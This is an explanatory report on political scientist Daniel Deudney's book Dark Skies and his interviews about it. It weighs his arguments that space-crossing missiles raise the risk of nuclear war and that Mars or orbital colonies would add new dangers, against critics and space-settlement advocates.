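# Daniel Deudney's talks and interviews on Dark Skies

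## The book and the record of Deudney's appearances

Daniel Deudney is an American political scientist at Johns Hopkins University and the author of *Dark Skies: Space Expansionism, Planetary Geopolitics, and the Ends of Humanity*, which Oxford University Press published in March 2020. According to the biography in Loyola University Maryland's *Modern Masters Reading Series*, he spent some years in Washington, first as a Senate aide on energy and the environment and then as a researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental think tank, before earning his doctorate at Princeton. An earlier book, *Bounding Power* (2007), on the theory of how republics keep themselves secure, shared the International Studies Association's Book of the Decade award.

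Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* that the main result of the Space Age so far has been to make global nuclear war more likely. In his view, people miss this because they don't count nuclear-armed ballistic missiles as space weapons, even though the long-range ones pass through space on the way to their targets. He says colonies on other worlds would add new threats to human survival without relieving the old ones. He therefore thinks humanity should stay focused on Earth and relinquish the quest for colonies, meaning deliberately give it up because of its dangers. This summary of his thesis comes from New Books Network, a group of author-interview podcasts, which wrote it for an episode with him.

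Deudney is concerned with what risk researchers call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He worries about both. A permanent tyranny would count as the second kind, even though it would leave people alive. Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space policy who reviewed the book for SpaceWatch.Global, quotes Deudney's charge that many visions of a human future in space "discount the potential for violence and totalitarianism". The "planetary geopolitics" of the subtitle is the study of how geography and technology shape power and security across the whole Earth, or several worlds. Bowen reads the new book as a continuation of *Bounding Power*, in which Deudney argued that the threat of nuclear extinction calls for deep changes in how humans govern the world.

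Deudney calls Earth "Oasis Earth", a small, living place surrounded by immense, uninhabitable space. According to the New Books Network summary, this picture is the most important practical finding of Space Age science. The finding came out of the space programmes, so anyone who relies on it as heavily as Deudney does has to think at least some space activity was worth the money.

### Space expansionism and technological futurism

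Deudney explained his two central terms in August 2020 to Michael Robinson, the host of Time to Eat the Dogs, a podcast about science, history and exploration. Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* prints part of the exchange. He described space expansionism as a roughly century-old body of thought and advocacy which holds that people "can go into space and should go into space", and that humanity will gain greatly from what they do there. Technological futurism is the much larger activity of "looking ahead and attempting to forecast technologies and to assess their potential consequences". Deudney calls space expansionism "one module" of it.

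The definition of space expansionism combines two claims, that expansion into space is feasible and that it is desirable. A person can accept one without the other, for example by thinking that a Mars settlement is possible but a terrible idea. Deudney doubts both claims, but the New Books Network summary covers "basic questions of feasibility" only briefly before turning to whether the ventures would do any good, which is the subject of most of his thesis.

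The definition is also wide, and does not mention colonies. Robinson pointed out that plenty of space technology, such as rovers and telescopes, requires no expansionism, and asked why futurists are so often expansionists. Deudney replied that space expansionism contains many different ideas, and that exploration to acquire knowledge is one of the most basic. He added that such exploration no longer needs humans much, since probes have become cheaper while keeping a person alive in space has not. So robotic probes fall under the doctrine he criticises, but he did not object to them. When Deudney or a host talks of rejecting space expansionism, they may mean only part of it.

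Deudney traces the wider practice back to Francis Bacon, the early seventeenth-century English statesman and philosopher who gave one of the clearest early accounts of inductive science, which works from observations to general conclusions. Deudney calls Bacon's *New Atlantis*, an unfinished tale about an island with a great house of research, "an exercise in technological futurism" and considers it in some ways a founding text of modern civilisation. In his reconstruction, Bacon reasoned that certain technologies had plainly mattered a great deal, though nobody knew where they came from, so it made sense to imagine what other technologies might exist and ask how far each was possible. Bacon expected his programme for acquiring knowledge to transform the human condition over time.

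By the late nineteenth century the results of that programme were obvious, and at the turn of the century writers such as H. G. Wells began forecasting in more sophisticated ways. In the twentieth century forecasting grew into routine work for military organisations, corporations and government agencies. Deudney treats space advocacy as a specialised branch of this forecasting, which modern societies have practised from the start.

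By tracing this ancestry, Deudney treats space advocacy as a kind of forecasting, which has to address both whether the technology is possible and what would follow if people built it. The ancestry is also respectable, so he is not treating the advocates as cranks. But a prediction's ancestry is not evidence against it, and Deudney is a technological futurist himself. His warning about what colonies would do to human security is also a forecast, open to the same doubts as the promises it answers. For his criticism to succeed, he has to show that the expansionists forecast badly, for instance by working out the benefits in detail but not the dangers, and his definitions alone cannot show that.

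### Nine appearances and their hosts

Deudney was making this case in public long before the book. He wrote a paper on space for the Worldwatch Institute in 1982. In early 2013, seven years before the book was published, he gave a lecture at Brown University titled "The Sky is the Limit: The Errors and Dangers of Space Expansionism". He was already using the term "space expansionism" and criticizing its proponents. The Brown Daily Herald's *Lecturer questions views on space exploration* (2013) reports that he told the audience that proponents had "developed an elaborate argument about why it's desirable to go into space".

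Deudney has made at least nine appearances since the book was published, for hosts with rather different interests. Robinson was interested in the history of exploration. John W. Traphagan, a scholar of religion and organisations, hosted the New Books Network episode, and the episode notes praise the book as exceptionally well researched. Deudney was also invited to discuss the politics of technology on *Episode 30* of Fully Automated, which is jokingly billed as a "space-aged communist podcast". TuneIn's listing dates the episode to 4 February 2021 and describes a series about controversies within the left, above all "the future of left strategy".

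James Pethokoukis has nearly the opposite outlook. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and writes a newsletter called *Faster, Please!*. The Niskanen Center's interview with him, *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised*, takes its title from the subtitle of one of his books. The notes to his interview with Deudney, on the podcast network Ricochet, begin with how exciting the unknown benefits of space are, then introduce Deudney as confident that expansion is the wrong path. They date *Dark Skies* to "March of last year", which puts the episode in 2021.

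The lawyer Robert Amsterdam talked to Deudney on his podcast *Departures* about space as a setting for conflict. *Space Expansionism, Planetary Geopolitics and the Future of Space Policy* (2022) was an online public lecture for LSE IDEAS, the foreign-policy think tank of the London School of Economics. Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Deudney on Humankind’s Nuclear Predicament* (2023) is about nuclear weapons, and its published description does not mention space. It is included because Deudney's account of the Space Age begins with nuclear war, but it isn't a suitable source for his views on space colonies.

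The two latest appearances had more topical settings. In November 2024 Eleanor Penny interviewed Deudney for the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, which titled the interview *The New Space Race Is an Arms Race*. A month earlier SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had caught a returning rocket, and Musk was about to take up a post alongside the incoming Trump administration. In February 2025 Deudney spoke to a small group of students and professors at Loyola University Maryland, in Baltimore. The university's *2025 Humanities Symposium* (2025) lists the talk among events related to a symposium called "Cry of the Earth, Cry of the Poor", where the novelist Amitav Ghosh gave the keynote on climate and migration. The Greyhound, the university's student newspaper, covered the talk.

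| Date | Host | Format | Main subject | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Michael Robinson, Time to Eat the Dogs | Podcast, 35 minutes | Definitions; the case against colonies | Partial transcript in Literary Hub |
| Undated | John W. Traphagan, New Books Network | Podcast | The whole thesis of the book | Description |
| 4 February 2021 | Fully Automated | Podcast, 92 minutes | Politics of technology and space | Description |
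| 2021 | James Pethokoukis, *Political Economy* | Podcast | Whether humans should expand into space | Description at Ricochet |
| Undated | Robert Amsterdam, *Departures* | Podcast | Space, conflict and survival | Description with one quoted sentence |
| 9 May 2022 | LSE IDEAS | Online lecture, 90-minute slot | Space policy and nuclear war | Advance notice from LSE |
| 6 February 2023 | Global Governance Forum | Podcast, 56 minutes | Nuclear weapons | Description |
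| 22 November 2024 | Eleanor Penny, Novara FM | Podcast | Militarisation of space; SpaceX and Musk | Description at Novara Media |
| 13 February 2025 | Loyola University Maryland | Campus talk | Technology and human survival; Mars | News report with quotations in The Greyhound |

The Loyola talk is the latest known appearance, with nothing further on record for the rest of 2025 or for 2026.

The list includes nobody from the community of researchers and donors who work specifically on existential risk, although the book's thesis bears directly on their concerns. *Dark Skies* does not seem to have reached them much in print either. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens by remarking that few people interested in longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority now) had engaged with the book. It did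 receive academic attention, including a review by Milligan (2024), *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, which also covered Brian Patrick Green's *Space Ethics*.

### How far the written record goes

Three of the podcasts and the LSE lecture total about four and a half hours, if the lecture filled its slot. The transcript in Literary Hub is about 800 words long, which is five or six minutes at an ordinary speaking pace. The full episode lasts 35 minutes, according to the listing in Podknife's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* (2020). The transcript ends while Deudney is still discussing bandwidth, before he says anything about the dangers of colonies, the episode's ostensible topic.

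The transcript also contains errors, and nobody seems to have corrected it against the audio. In it, Deudney credits advances in solid-state physics for "Internet censors", where he must have said "sensors", and gives Bacon "a much, much larger stick", which makes better sense as "shtick". The meaning of his definitions is still reliable because he repeats and illustrates them, but an argument that depended on one of his exact words would be less so.

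The Greyhound mixes quotations from Deudney with the reporter's paraphrase, often within a paragraph. It quotes him on "gathering storms", including pandemics and atomic threats. It also quotes his remark about transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings by technical means, that technology is nearing the point where "the very fabric of humanity might potentially be rewoven". These quotations show that in 2025 his concern about space was part of a broader worry about powerful technologies. The harsher claim that the expansionists' goals are largely science fiction and the vanity projects of billionaires is the reporter's account of the book. Deudney may well think so, but the article does not quote him saying it.

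The descriptions are even weaker evidence, because they mostly record what a host or publicist thought would interest listeners. Some also share text, so their agreement is little evidence of what Deudney told each host. Literary Hub's *How the Quest for Space Endangers Earth*, a listing for the Traphagan episode, repeats the New Books Network summary nearly word for word. The summary's "trillions of miles" of inhospitable space also appear in the notes to *Departures*.

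The descriptions differ on whether Deudney wants humanity to give up colonizing space or postpone it. In the New Books Network description, he wants humanity to "fully relinquish the quest" for colonies. In the Ricochet description, he wants it to improve matters on Earth "before we even think about expanding into space", and the notes from Robert Amsterdam also put Earth "first". In the LSE notice, he asks how space assets might help solve problems on Earth. Both giving up colonies and postponing them are compatible with keeping satellites. Deudney may have adapted his message to each audience, or hosts may have softened a position they found too stark. The second seems likelier for a podcast whose listeners like growth. Either way, the blurbs don't reliably show how strict his remedy is.

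The descriptions preserve disagreement least of all. Pethokoukis had more reason than any other host to press Deudney on what humanity might lose by staying on Earth, but the Ricochet notes include none of his questions or Deudney's answers.

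## Missiles, space weapons and nuclear war

In *Dark Skies*, Deudney argues at length that the Space Age has, on balance, made nuclear war more likely. He summarised this claim in an interview with the political theorist Luis Cabrera published four years earlier, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016). He told Cabrera that humanity's "largest space program to-date" is the system of ballistic missiles for delivering nuclear explosives.

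The reasoning is mostly about speed. Missiles that cross space arrive quickly, so the country under attack has little warning. This encourages governments to keep their forces ready to launch at once, which makes an accidental war more likely.

### From flight path to launch decision

A long-range missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes after launch, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The warhead then coasts under gravity alone until it re-enters the atmosphere. For an intercontinental missile, this coasting phase typically lasts 25 to 35 minutes, according to Physics Today's *Boost-phase defense against intercontinental ballistic missiles*.

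Orbital mechanics gives the altitude. On the path that needs the least energy, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the peak height is

h = (R/2) × (sin(θ/2) + cos(θ/2) − 1)

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km, and θ is the angle between launch point and target, measured at the Earth's centre. A target 10,000 km away is about a quarter of the way round the world, so θ is 90 degrees. The warhead then climbs to about 1,300 km, roughly three times as high as the International Space Station, and the flight takes about 32 minutes.

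Wendy Whitman Cobb, in *Book Reviews*, objects that neither Deudney nor the international community has defined where space begins, so some lower-flying missiles might not count as reaching space. A short-range missile peaks at about a quarter of its range, so one with a range of 300 km reaches only about 75 km, below the 100 km line that many people use. Intercontinental missiles rise above any plausible boundary.

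A jet bomber flying at 900 km/h would need about 11 hours to cover the same 10,000 km, and its commanders could call it back. The Heritage Foundation (2021) says the United States has "30 minutes or less" to deal with an intercontinental missile. Submarines can fire from closer, which leaves even less time.

Leaders who expect an attack to destroy their missiles in their silos have a reason to launch before the warheads land. They would have to decide within minutes, on sensor data alone, and a false alarm could start a war. Deudney made this argument in 1983 in a short book, *Whole Earth Security*. Looking back on it in 2016, he said missiles were so fast that "there would be no time" for humans to take part in the crucial decisions, which made fully automatic weapons attractive. He named them "destruction entrusted automatic devices", or DEAD.

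The weak point in Deudney's argument is the step from short warning to immediate launch. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether the alarm is real. Deudney accepts this, but he told Cabrera that the secure retaliatory forces of the nuclear age depended on the sea being opaque to sensors, and that cheap underwater drones and better computing seemed to be ending that. If he is right, the pressure to launch early will grow. But many of those submarines carry ballistic missiles, so the technology that shortens warning also arms the submarines that make it safe to wait.

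### The claim in four appearances

The notes to the New Books Network interview contain the boldest version of the claim, that a greater likelihood of global nuclear war is "the major result" of the Space Age. This wording almost certainly comes from the publisher, since the bookseller NHBS's *Dark Skies* page has the same sentences. The notes are therefore poor evidence of what Deudney told Traphagan, though they are good evidence of how Oxford University Press sold the book. The LSE notice for the 2022 lecture has a more cautious version, in which the increased likelihood is "one of the most important consequences" of space activities. That is much easier to defend because it doesn't require ranking nuclear danger against every other effect of satellites and rockets.

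In the notes to his podcast, Robert Amsterdam mentions "hypersonic missiles being seen as space weapons". This wording muddles Deudney's argument, which is about missiles that coast above the atmosphere. Long-range ballistic warheads do travel at hypersonic speed, but "hypersonic missile" usually refers to newer weapons that glide or cruise through the atmosphere. The notes also quote Deudney as saying, "Space is an inherently violent environment". He explained in a 2023 essay that objects in orbit move so fast that a stray bolt or even a fleck of paint can disable a satellite. The remark is about physics and doesn't show that space makes governments more warlike.

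According to the host of the Global Governance Forum interview, Deudney compared having nuclear weapons to living in a house with boxes of dynamite on short fuses, where someone has the authority to blow the house up in some circumstances. The short fuses represent the speed of missiles, and the person with authority represents a head of government who can order a launch. A nuclear war would also ruin the ground the house stands on, for later generations as well. The comparison conveys the recklessness of keeping nuclear weapons, but it leaves out the reason governments give for keeping them, which is that other states have them too.

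### Does it matter what missiles are called?

Bowen finds Deudney's definition of a space weapon logical but impractical. He notes that nobody calls an arrow an air weapon, though it flies through the air from one place on the ground to another. Deudney does not seem to have replied, but his book suggests an answer. In a passage that Whitman Cobb quotes, he calls missiles space weapons because they depend on space "intrinsically, not incidentally". The arrow isn't a good counterexample because it needs air only to steady its flight, whereas a long-range warhead needs the near-vacuum of space, where drag won't stop it from coasting for thousands of kilometres at several kilometres per second. Deudney's usage is still unusual, as he admits, because nearly everyone else reserves the term for weapons that sit in orbit or attack things there.

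Whitman Cobb thinks Deudney's case against space technology largely depends on defining missiles as space weapons. But the danger is the same under any name, since the warning time is still only half an hour. The abstract of *Dark skies* in Oxford's online edition makes the same claim without the label, attributing the danger to the use of space "as a corridor for long-range bombardment".

Space exploration may have a good record if missiles belong to the history of nuclear weapons, but it has a grim one if they count as part of the space enterprise. *Not so dark skies*, a defence of space settlement in The Space Review, takes the first view. It compares Deudney's argument to blaming the car industry for tank warfare and notes that the American space programme did without intercontinental missiles after its first launchers. The two histories are more closely connected than this comparison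 suggests. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) describes Sputnik, the first satellite, as also a demonstration of the technology for intercontinental nuclear war, and rockets that launch satellites can still deliver warheads. But *Not so dark skies* is right that abandoning space settlement would be unlikely to reduce the missile threat, so Deudney needs separate arguments against colonies.

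Classing nuclear missiles as space weapons can support opposing policies. The Heritage Foundation's *Slipping the Surly Bonds of the Real World*, which opposes space arms control, starts from almost the same premise as Deudney. It argues that any country with a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile can attack satellites, so space is already weaponised, and that this counts against trying to keep weapons out. Deudney concludes that nuclear arms control has really been space arms control all along, and that there should be more of it.

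Bowen's more serious objection is that countries can fight a nuclear war without intercontinental missiles. Deudney can accept this, because he claims only that missiles make such a war more likely. To test that claim, we should compare our world with one where the nuclear powers had only slower weapons. Leaders there would have hours to check whether an alarm was real. But bombers parked on airfields are easy targets for a surprise attack, and a government that feared losing all of them might be tempted to strike first, so it isn't obvious which world would be safer.

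### Satellites and deterrence

Bowen also thinks Deudney overlooks how satellites contribute to stability. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch, well before the warhead rises above a distant radar's horizon, and they give leaders a second source for checking a radar alarm. Photographs from orbit let governments count one another's silos and bombers, which made treaties limiting them workable. Bowen concludes that space technology has been both stabilising and destabilising, and is inherently neither.

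These benefits should be weighted differently. Early warning mostly restores some of the time that missiles removed, so it offsets part of the harm Deudney describes. Treaty verification is a more independent benefit, and Deudney told Cabrera that arms control had been "our most successful space program", judged by its contribution to human survival. This complicates his own assessment, because if arms control counts as a space activity, the Space Age has produced both the danger and one of the main restraints on it, and its net effect is harder to know.

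Deudney does have an answer on surveillance, which he gave in *Whole Earth Security*, long before Bowen's review. He described a "transparency revolution" in which satellites, seismic sensors and underwater microphones were making military forces visible in real time. Many people welcomed this. But images that verify a treaty can also be used to find targets, and Deudney warned that complete transparency would be dangerous because an enemy can destroy a force it can always locate.

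In *An Inflection Point for Space*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the nuclear-policy scholar George Perkovich admires Dark Skies and shares much of its alarm. But he calls Deudney "half right" on arms control. He agrees that it makes rivals more predictable to each other, and thinks Deudney fails to appreciate that nuclear deterrence may also have reduced conflict among the major powers. Perkovich adds that Deudney, who wants to dismantle all nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, ignores how many new ballistic missiles are designed for conventional warheads. These missiles make a ban harder to design. They also give Deudney another reason to worry, because a government may not be able to tell whether an approaching missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

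Deudney told Cabrera that the likelihood of deterrence failing is "essentially unanswerable". He can still argue about whether missiles raised or lowered the risk without knowing its size, and the mechanism he describes is real. But his claim about their net effect is a judgement that nobody can test by rerunning history without missiles, and it deserves less confidence than the publisher's phrase "fact conveniently obscured" implies.

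### The weapons the United States disclosed in 2026

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". This was the first US acknowledgement of deploying weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Meink did not say how they work. Salter (2026), in *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, quotes a Space Force statement about "kinetic and non-kinetic means", which would cover physical destruction and techniques such as jamming. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional ones.

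These are space weapons by any definition, but they don't fit Deudney's missile argument, because their declared purpose is to control space and they don't shorten a warhead's flight. They matter to his conclusion for a different reason. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said a day later that the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association infers that the Pentagon might disable other countries' satellites when they support military operations.

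Some satellites serve nuclear forces too. The United States is modernising its satellites for missile warning and nuclear command, as *Modernizing Nuclear Command and Control in Space* (War on the Rocks, 2025) discusses. A government that lost such satellites during a conventional war might think a nuclear strike was coming and have very little time to check. Perkovich wrote in 2022 that a Pentagon official had told him the most likely trigger for nuclear war was American and Chinese attacks on each other's space assets in a war that began conventionally. That is one unnamed official's opinion, but it supports Deudney's fear without redefining missiles.

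Deudney is not known to have commented on the announcement. In the book he recommended preventing the deployment of orbiting weapons designed to attack other objects in orbit, so policy has moved against his advice. It is unclear whether the danger of war rose in September 2026, when the United States ended its ambiguity about weapons it already had. A rival that knows about them might be more cautious or might build its own.

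### Diverting asteroids towards Earth

Deudney also worries that technology for deflecting asteroids could be used as a weapon. In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, at about 22,000 km/h to change its path slightly. In *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, Deudney (2023) welcomed the test as a possible turning point in human survival but called the technology a double-edged sword. Protecting Earth, mining asteroids and bombarding an enemy all involve redirecting asteroids and differ mainly in intent. By his rough estimate, the objects whose orbits could cross Earth's path have ten million to a hundred million times the destructive potential of all nuclear weapons.

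The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro called this the "deflection dilemma". They thought people would be more likely to misuse the technology than to need it, because dangerous natural impacts are so rare, and they urged delay in testing it. Deudney prefers that the leading spacefaring states conduct all such tests together. Perkovich thinks a joint programme could temper their rivalry. Bowen is sceptical of such hopes, because cooperation in space has tended to follow good relations on Earth. For example, American and Soviet crews docked in orbit in 1975 after their governments had begun to get along.

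It is also much harder to make an asteroid hit Earth than to make it miss. Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a defender only has to make an asteroid arrive a few minutes early or late. An attacker has to predict its course precisely, perhaps decades ahead, allowing for effects as small as the pressure of sunlight. The Space Review article makes this point and adds that a large asteroid might not pass near a chosen target for centuries, that astronomers tracking it would probably notice the change in its course, and that nuclear weapons are easier to aim and hide. Its author concedes that an industry which routinely moved asteroids would someday make targeting practical. Deudney expects mining to require moving asteroids routinely, but the article's author expects miners to take their factories to the asteroids and send home only the refined products.

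Deudney concedes that the military appeal of a large impact in wars between countries on Earth is "probably quite low", because it would wreck the attacker's climate too. His most plausible scenarios require an attacker who lives off Earth, and they begin with established colonies on Mars or among the asteroids.

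## Mars, Musk and Bezos: would colonies make humanity safer?

Deudney's fear of attackers living beyond Earth conflicts with the best-known reason for settling Mars. Elon Musk offers a version of the backup argument, the claim that a self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth would let humanity survive a disaster that destroyed civilisation here. He told Fox News that Mars is "life insurance for life collectively" (Carnahan, 2025, *Elon Musk shares vision of Mars as 'life insurance' for humanity*).

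He also said the city has to keep growing after supply ships from Earth stop coming. If it still needs them, he said, "we have not created life insurance". A city that can do without them would probably have to be very large. In a clip on Undark's podcast episode *What Should We Risk to Settle Space?* (2025), Musk speaks of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, eventually taking "hundreds of thousands, if not millions of people" to Mars.

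The first disaster he mentioned to Fox was the expansion of the Sun. The Sun has about five billion years left, and slow warming will make Earth uninhabitable before then, but not for hundreds of millions of years. The case for settling Mars urgently has to rest on nearer disasters, such as nuclear war, which also worry Deudney.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, instead proposed moving heavy industry off Earth and housing a growing population in huge rotating habitats, an idea he took from the physicist Gerard O'Neill. In the May 2019 talk in Washington where he made the proposal, he imagined as many as a trillion people living across the solar system. Bezos presents the move as a way to protect Earth while the economy keeps growing, and has rejected the idea of a backup planet. Dale Skran adds in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing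 Space Settlement* (2024) that industry would leave first and that large-scale emigration might never happen. Skran wrote the critique for the journal of the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for settlement.

Musk plans to colonise Mars, but Bezos favours habitats in orbit. The New Books Network notes on *Dark skies* wrongly attribute the Mars plan to both men. Some of Deudney's objections to Mars don't apply to orbital habitats.

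In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had put the Moon first. He wrote that a city there might take less than ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). *Elon Musk shifts focus to ‘self-growing city’ on the moon*, a Reuters story in The Independent, adds that SpaceX still intended to start on a Mars city within five to seven years. Musk said his priority was "securing the future of civilization". For that purpose, though, the Moon is a weaker safeguard than Mars. It has very little of the carbon and nitrogen settlers would need to grow food, so they would find it harder to manage without supply ships. It is also only about three days from Earth, so a war here could reach it.

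The published text of Deudney's appearances does not quote him on Musk or Bezos by name. Novara Media calls Musk an "avatar for this new era of space expansion" in its own description of the 2024 interview. Deudney thinks Mars is a bad place to live and that a colony that overcame this would be dangerous.

### Is Mars as bad as Deudney says?

According to The Greyhound, Deudney told an audience at Loyola in February 2025 that Mars is "tens of millions of miles away", with extremely thin air, no oxygen and only 40% of Earth's gravity. He also said its atmosphere is "filled with chlorine dust, lethal to humans". NASA's figures support most of this.

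According to NASA, Mars is between 34 million and 249 million miles from Earth, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Deudney's "tens of millions" is therefore right only around the closest approaches, and he understated his case. The trip takes about seven months, and good launch opportunities come roughly every 26 months, so a colony in trouble might wait more than two years for help. The same distance would make Mars useful as a backup, because a pandemic on Earth could not easily spread there.

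The Martian atmosphere is about 95% carbon dioxide and less than 0.2% oxygen, and its pressure is under 1% of Earth's at sea level. "No oxygen" is therefore slightly inaccurate, but there is far too little for people to breathe. Settlers could make oxygen from the carbon dioxide, as a NASA device called MOXIE did on Mars between 2021 and 2023. MOXIE produced 122 grams in total, enough for one person for about three and a half hours.

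Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, so Deudney's figure is a fair rounding. Nobody knows whether children would develop normally there, because people have lived for long periods only in Earth's gravity or near weightlessness.

The reference to "chlorine dust" is a mistake. In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found perchlorates in Martian soil, at roughly half a percent by weight. Perchlorates are salts in which each chlorine atom is bound to four oxygen atoms. Like table salt, they contain chlorine but are very different from chlorine gas. They can interfere with the thyroid gland's uptake of iodine, so settlers would have to keep the dust out of their homes and wash the soil before growing food in it. The dust is a serious nuisance and a long-term health risk, but the word "lethal" fits the thin air much better.

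StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, Visions of the Future with Adam Becker* lists radiation alongside perchlorates among the obstacles to Musk's plans, but Deudney's quoted remarks don't mention it. NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts a day on the Martian surface, roughly a hundred times the natural background on Earth. Settlers could reduce their exposure by living underground.

Little of this applies to Bezos's habitats. A rotating habitat presses its inhabitants against the outer wall with an acceleration equal to the radius times the square of the rotation rate. A wheel with a radius of 224 metres, turning twice a minute, would match Earth's gravity. Skran says that advocates have always planned on rotation, and that a thick layer of lunar soil, asteroid rock or water would stop the radiation. But builders would have to supply the ground as well as the air.

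Colonies in a harsh environment would probably be expensive and might fail, but a failed colony wouldn't threaten anyone on Earth. Deudney's second objection assumes that engineers have solved these problems and the colony is thriving.

### How a thriving colony could endanger Earth

In a passage of the book that Skran quotes, Deudney expects colonies "large enough to provide catastrophic risk insurance" to become politically independent. Musk's test requires a city that can survive without Earth, which would give it much less reason to obey Earth.

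In his 2016 interview with Luis Cabrera, Deudney had already described what might follow. Before the globalisation of the last five centuries, he said, humans lived in something like an archipelago of separate societies. Spreading across the solar system would recreate that condition as a "solar archipelago", with "Island Earth" at a disadvantage. Settlers would share no government with Earth, and the distances would make it hard to create one or to check what anyone was building. They would also have the civil technologies needed for such a spread, whose destructive potential Deudney thinks would "vastly exceed" that of nuclear weapons. His main example is diverting asteroids.

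Earth's gravity makes its position worse. Anything that falls to Earth from far away arrives at 11 km/s or more, while defenders have to supply the same energy to escape Earth's gravity.

*Dark Skies* grades six dangers from settlement, which The Space Review lists with Deudney's names for them:

| Deudney's name | Danger | Grade in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical malefic | Wars between worlds, and later between species | Catastrophic |
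| Natural threat amplification | Asteroids aimed at Earth | Catastrophic |
| Restraint reversal | The loss of treaty limits on nuclear and other dangerous technologies | Serious |
| Hierarchy enablement | A totalitarian government of Earth | Serious |
| Alien generation | The division of humanity into separate species | Existential |
| Monster multiplication | Disasters that nobody can foresee | Existential |

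In Deudney's view, Bezos's and Musk's plans both risk producing a world government, but in different ways. Bezos's plan involves large structures in orbit. Deudney argued in 2016 that any engineering project big enough to solve Earth's energy or resource problems from space would have "an inherent military capability with planetary reach", even if its builders meant it to be peaceful. Whoever controlled it could dominate everyone on Earth. Musk's Mars colony would lead Earth's states to unite against a rival world and surround the planet with weapons. Deudney expects a government formed this way to be highly hierarchical.

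He doesn't expect the colonies to be free either. Cabrera quoted a summary of Deudney's 2013 talk that called them "more likely to be micro-totalitarian than free". That is plausible because whoever runs the air supply of a sealed town has a power over its residents that no government on Earth has.

Many expansionists hope that settlers will adapt their bodies to new worlds, and Deudney's species argument starts from this hope. He thinks genetic engineering could make the change happen very fast. The result would be several intelligent species with advanced weapons, and he asked Cabrera, "What could go wrong?" His argument covers both a new species killing the old one, which would be a disaster on anyone's view, and humans gradually turning into something else. In the second case, whether humanity had ended would depend on what one values about being human.

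The weakest step in Deudney's argument is from independence to war. States without a common government often live in peace for generations, as the United States and Canada have. In 2016 Deudney said only that we should presume a large potential for violent conflict unless we have a reason to think anarchy between worlds would be gentler than anarchy on Earth. That puts the burden of proof on the settlers, which seems reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible, but it doesn't tell us how likely war would be.

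Deudney also admitted that "none of this is about to happen anytime soon". For now, he worries about the falling cost of launches, SpaceX's main achievement. He compared it to making uranium enrichment cheaper, because it brings closer a large-scale expansion into space that he thinks nobody should want and that would be very hard to stop once it had begun.

### How much new danger would cancel the benefit?

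To illustrate with an example that isn't Deudney's, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct over some long period if everyone stays on Earth. If a colony would survive half of those disasters, the extinction risk from them falls to 5%. The colony then makes humanity safer overall only if it creates less than about 5 percentage points of new extinction risk.

In general, with p for the original risk, s for the share of disasters the colony would survive and r for the new risk it creates, the colony helps only if

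p × (1 − s) + r < p, or r < p × s

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. A colony that would survive only a tenth of the disasters could add no more than 1 percentage point. If the original risk were 1% and the colony would survive half the disasters, the limit would be half a point. So the more danger people think Earth is in, the more reason they have to want a colony, and the harder they should find it to accept Deudney's conclusion. This is awkward for Deudney, who told Cabrera that the use of nuclear weapons was becoming more likely.

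Only dangers that would kill everyone, colonists included, count towards r. By the book's grades, wars between worlds and asteroid attacks would be catastrophes short of extinction, so most of r would have to come from the two most speculative items on the list, humanity's division into species and unforeseeable disasters.

But deaths short of extinction matter too. If a Mars colony destroyed Earth and survived, humanity would go on, but more than eight billion people would be dead. Each percentage point added to that risk means more than 80 million expected deaths. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future may accept the added risk in exchange for a backup, but someone who cares mainly about the people alive on Earth has little reason to.

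### What the advocates dispute

Al Globus, an engineer, wrote the reply to Deudney in The Space Review. He also published a French version, which lists him as a research engineer for San José State University working with NASA's Ames Research Center (Globus 2022). His main complaint is that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them, and never puts a number on anything. The complaint is fair, because the original risk p belongs in any such comparison. But Globus and Skran don't estimate the chance of war between settlements either.

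In The Space Review, Globus lists five threats to a humanity confined to Earth: asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and runaway technology. He thinks an advanced settlement society could outlast nearly all of them and then repopulate Earth. Deudney would agree that these threats are real, but Globus assumes the advanced society instead of showing that anyone can build it. He also leaves out a cheaper alternative, a well-stocked shelter on Earth. Even after a large asteroid impact, Earth would have thicker air, more water and better gravity than Mars.

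Another problem for the backup argument is that a colony would do very little to protect humanity for the next several generations. Its advocates concede most of this. Skran expects a truly self-supporting civilisation in space to take centuries, says that humanity's chances of survival will "materially improve" only then, and doubts that Musk believes his own dates. In *Lunacy*, Jeff Foust (2026) reviews a book by the philosopher Ben Bramble that attacks the backup argument, among other promises. Foust finds Bramble's criticism wildly off-target at times, but he too calls a million-person city on Mars within 25 years unrealistic.

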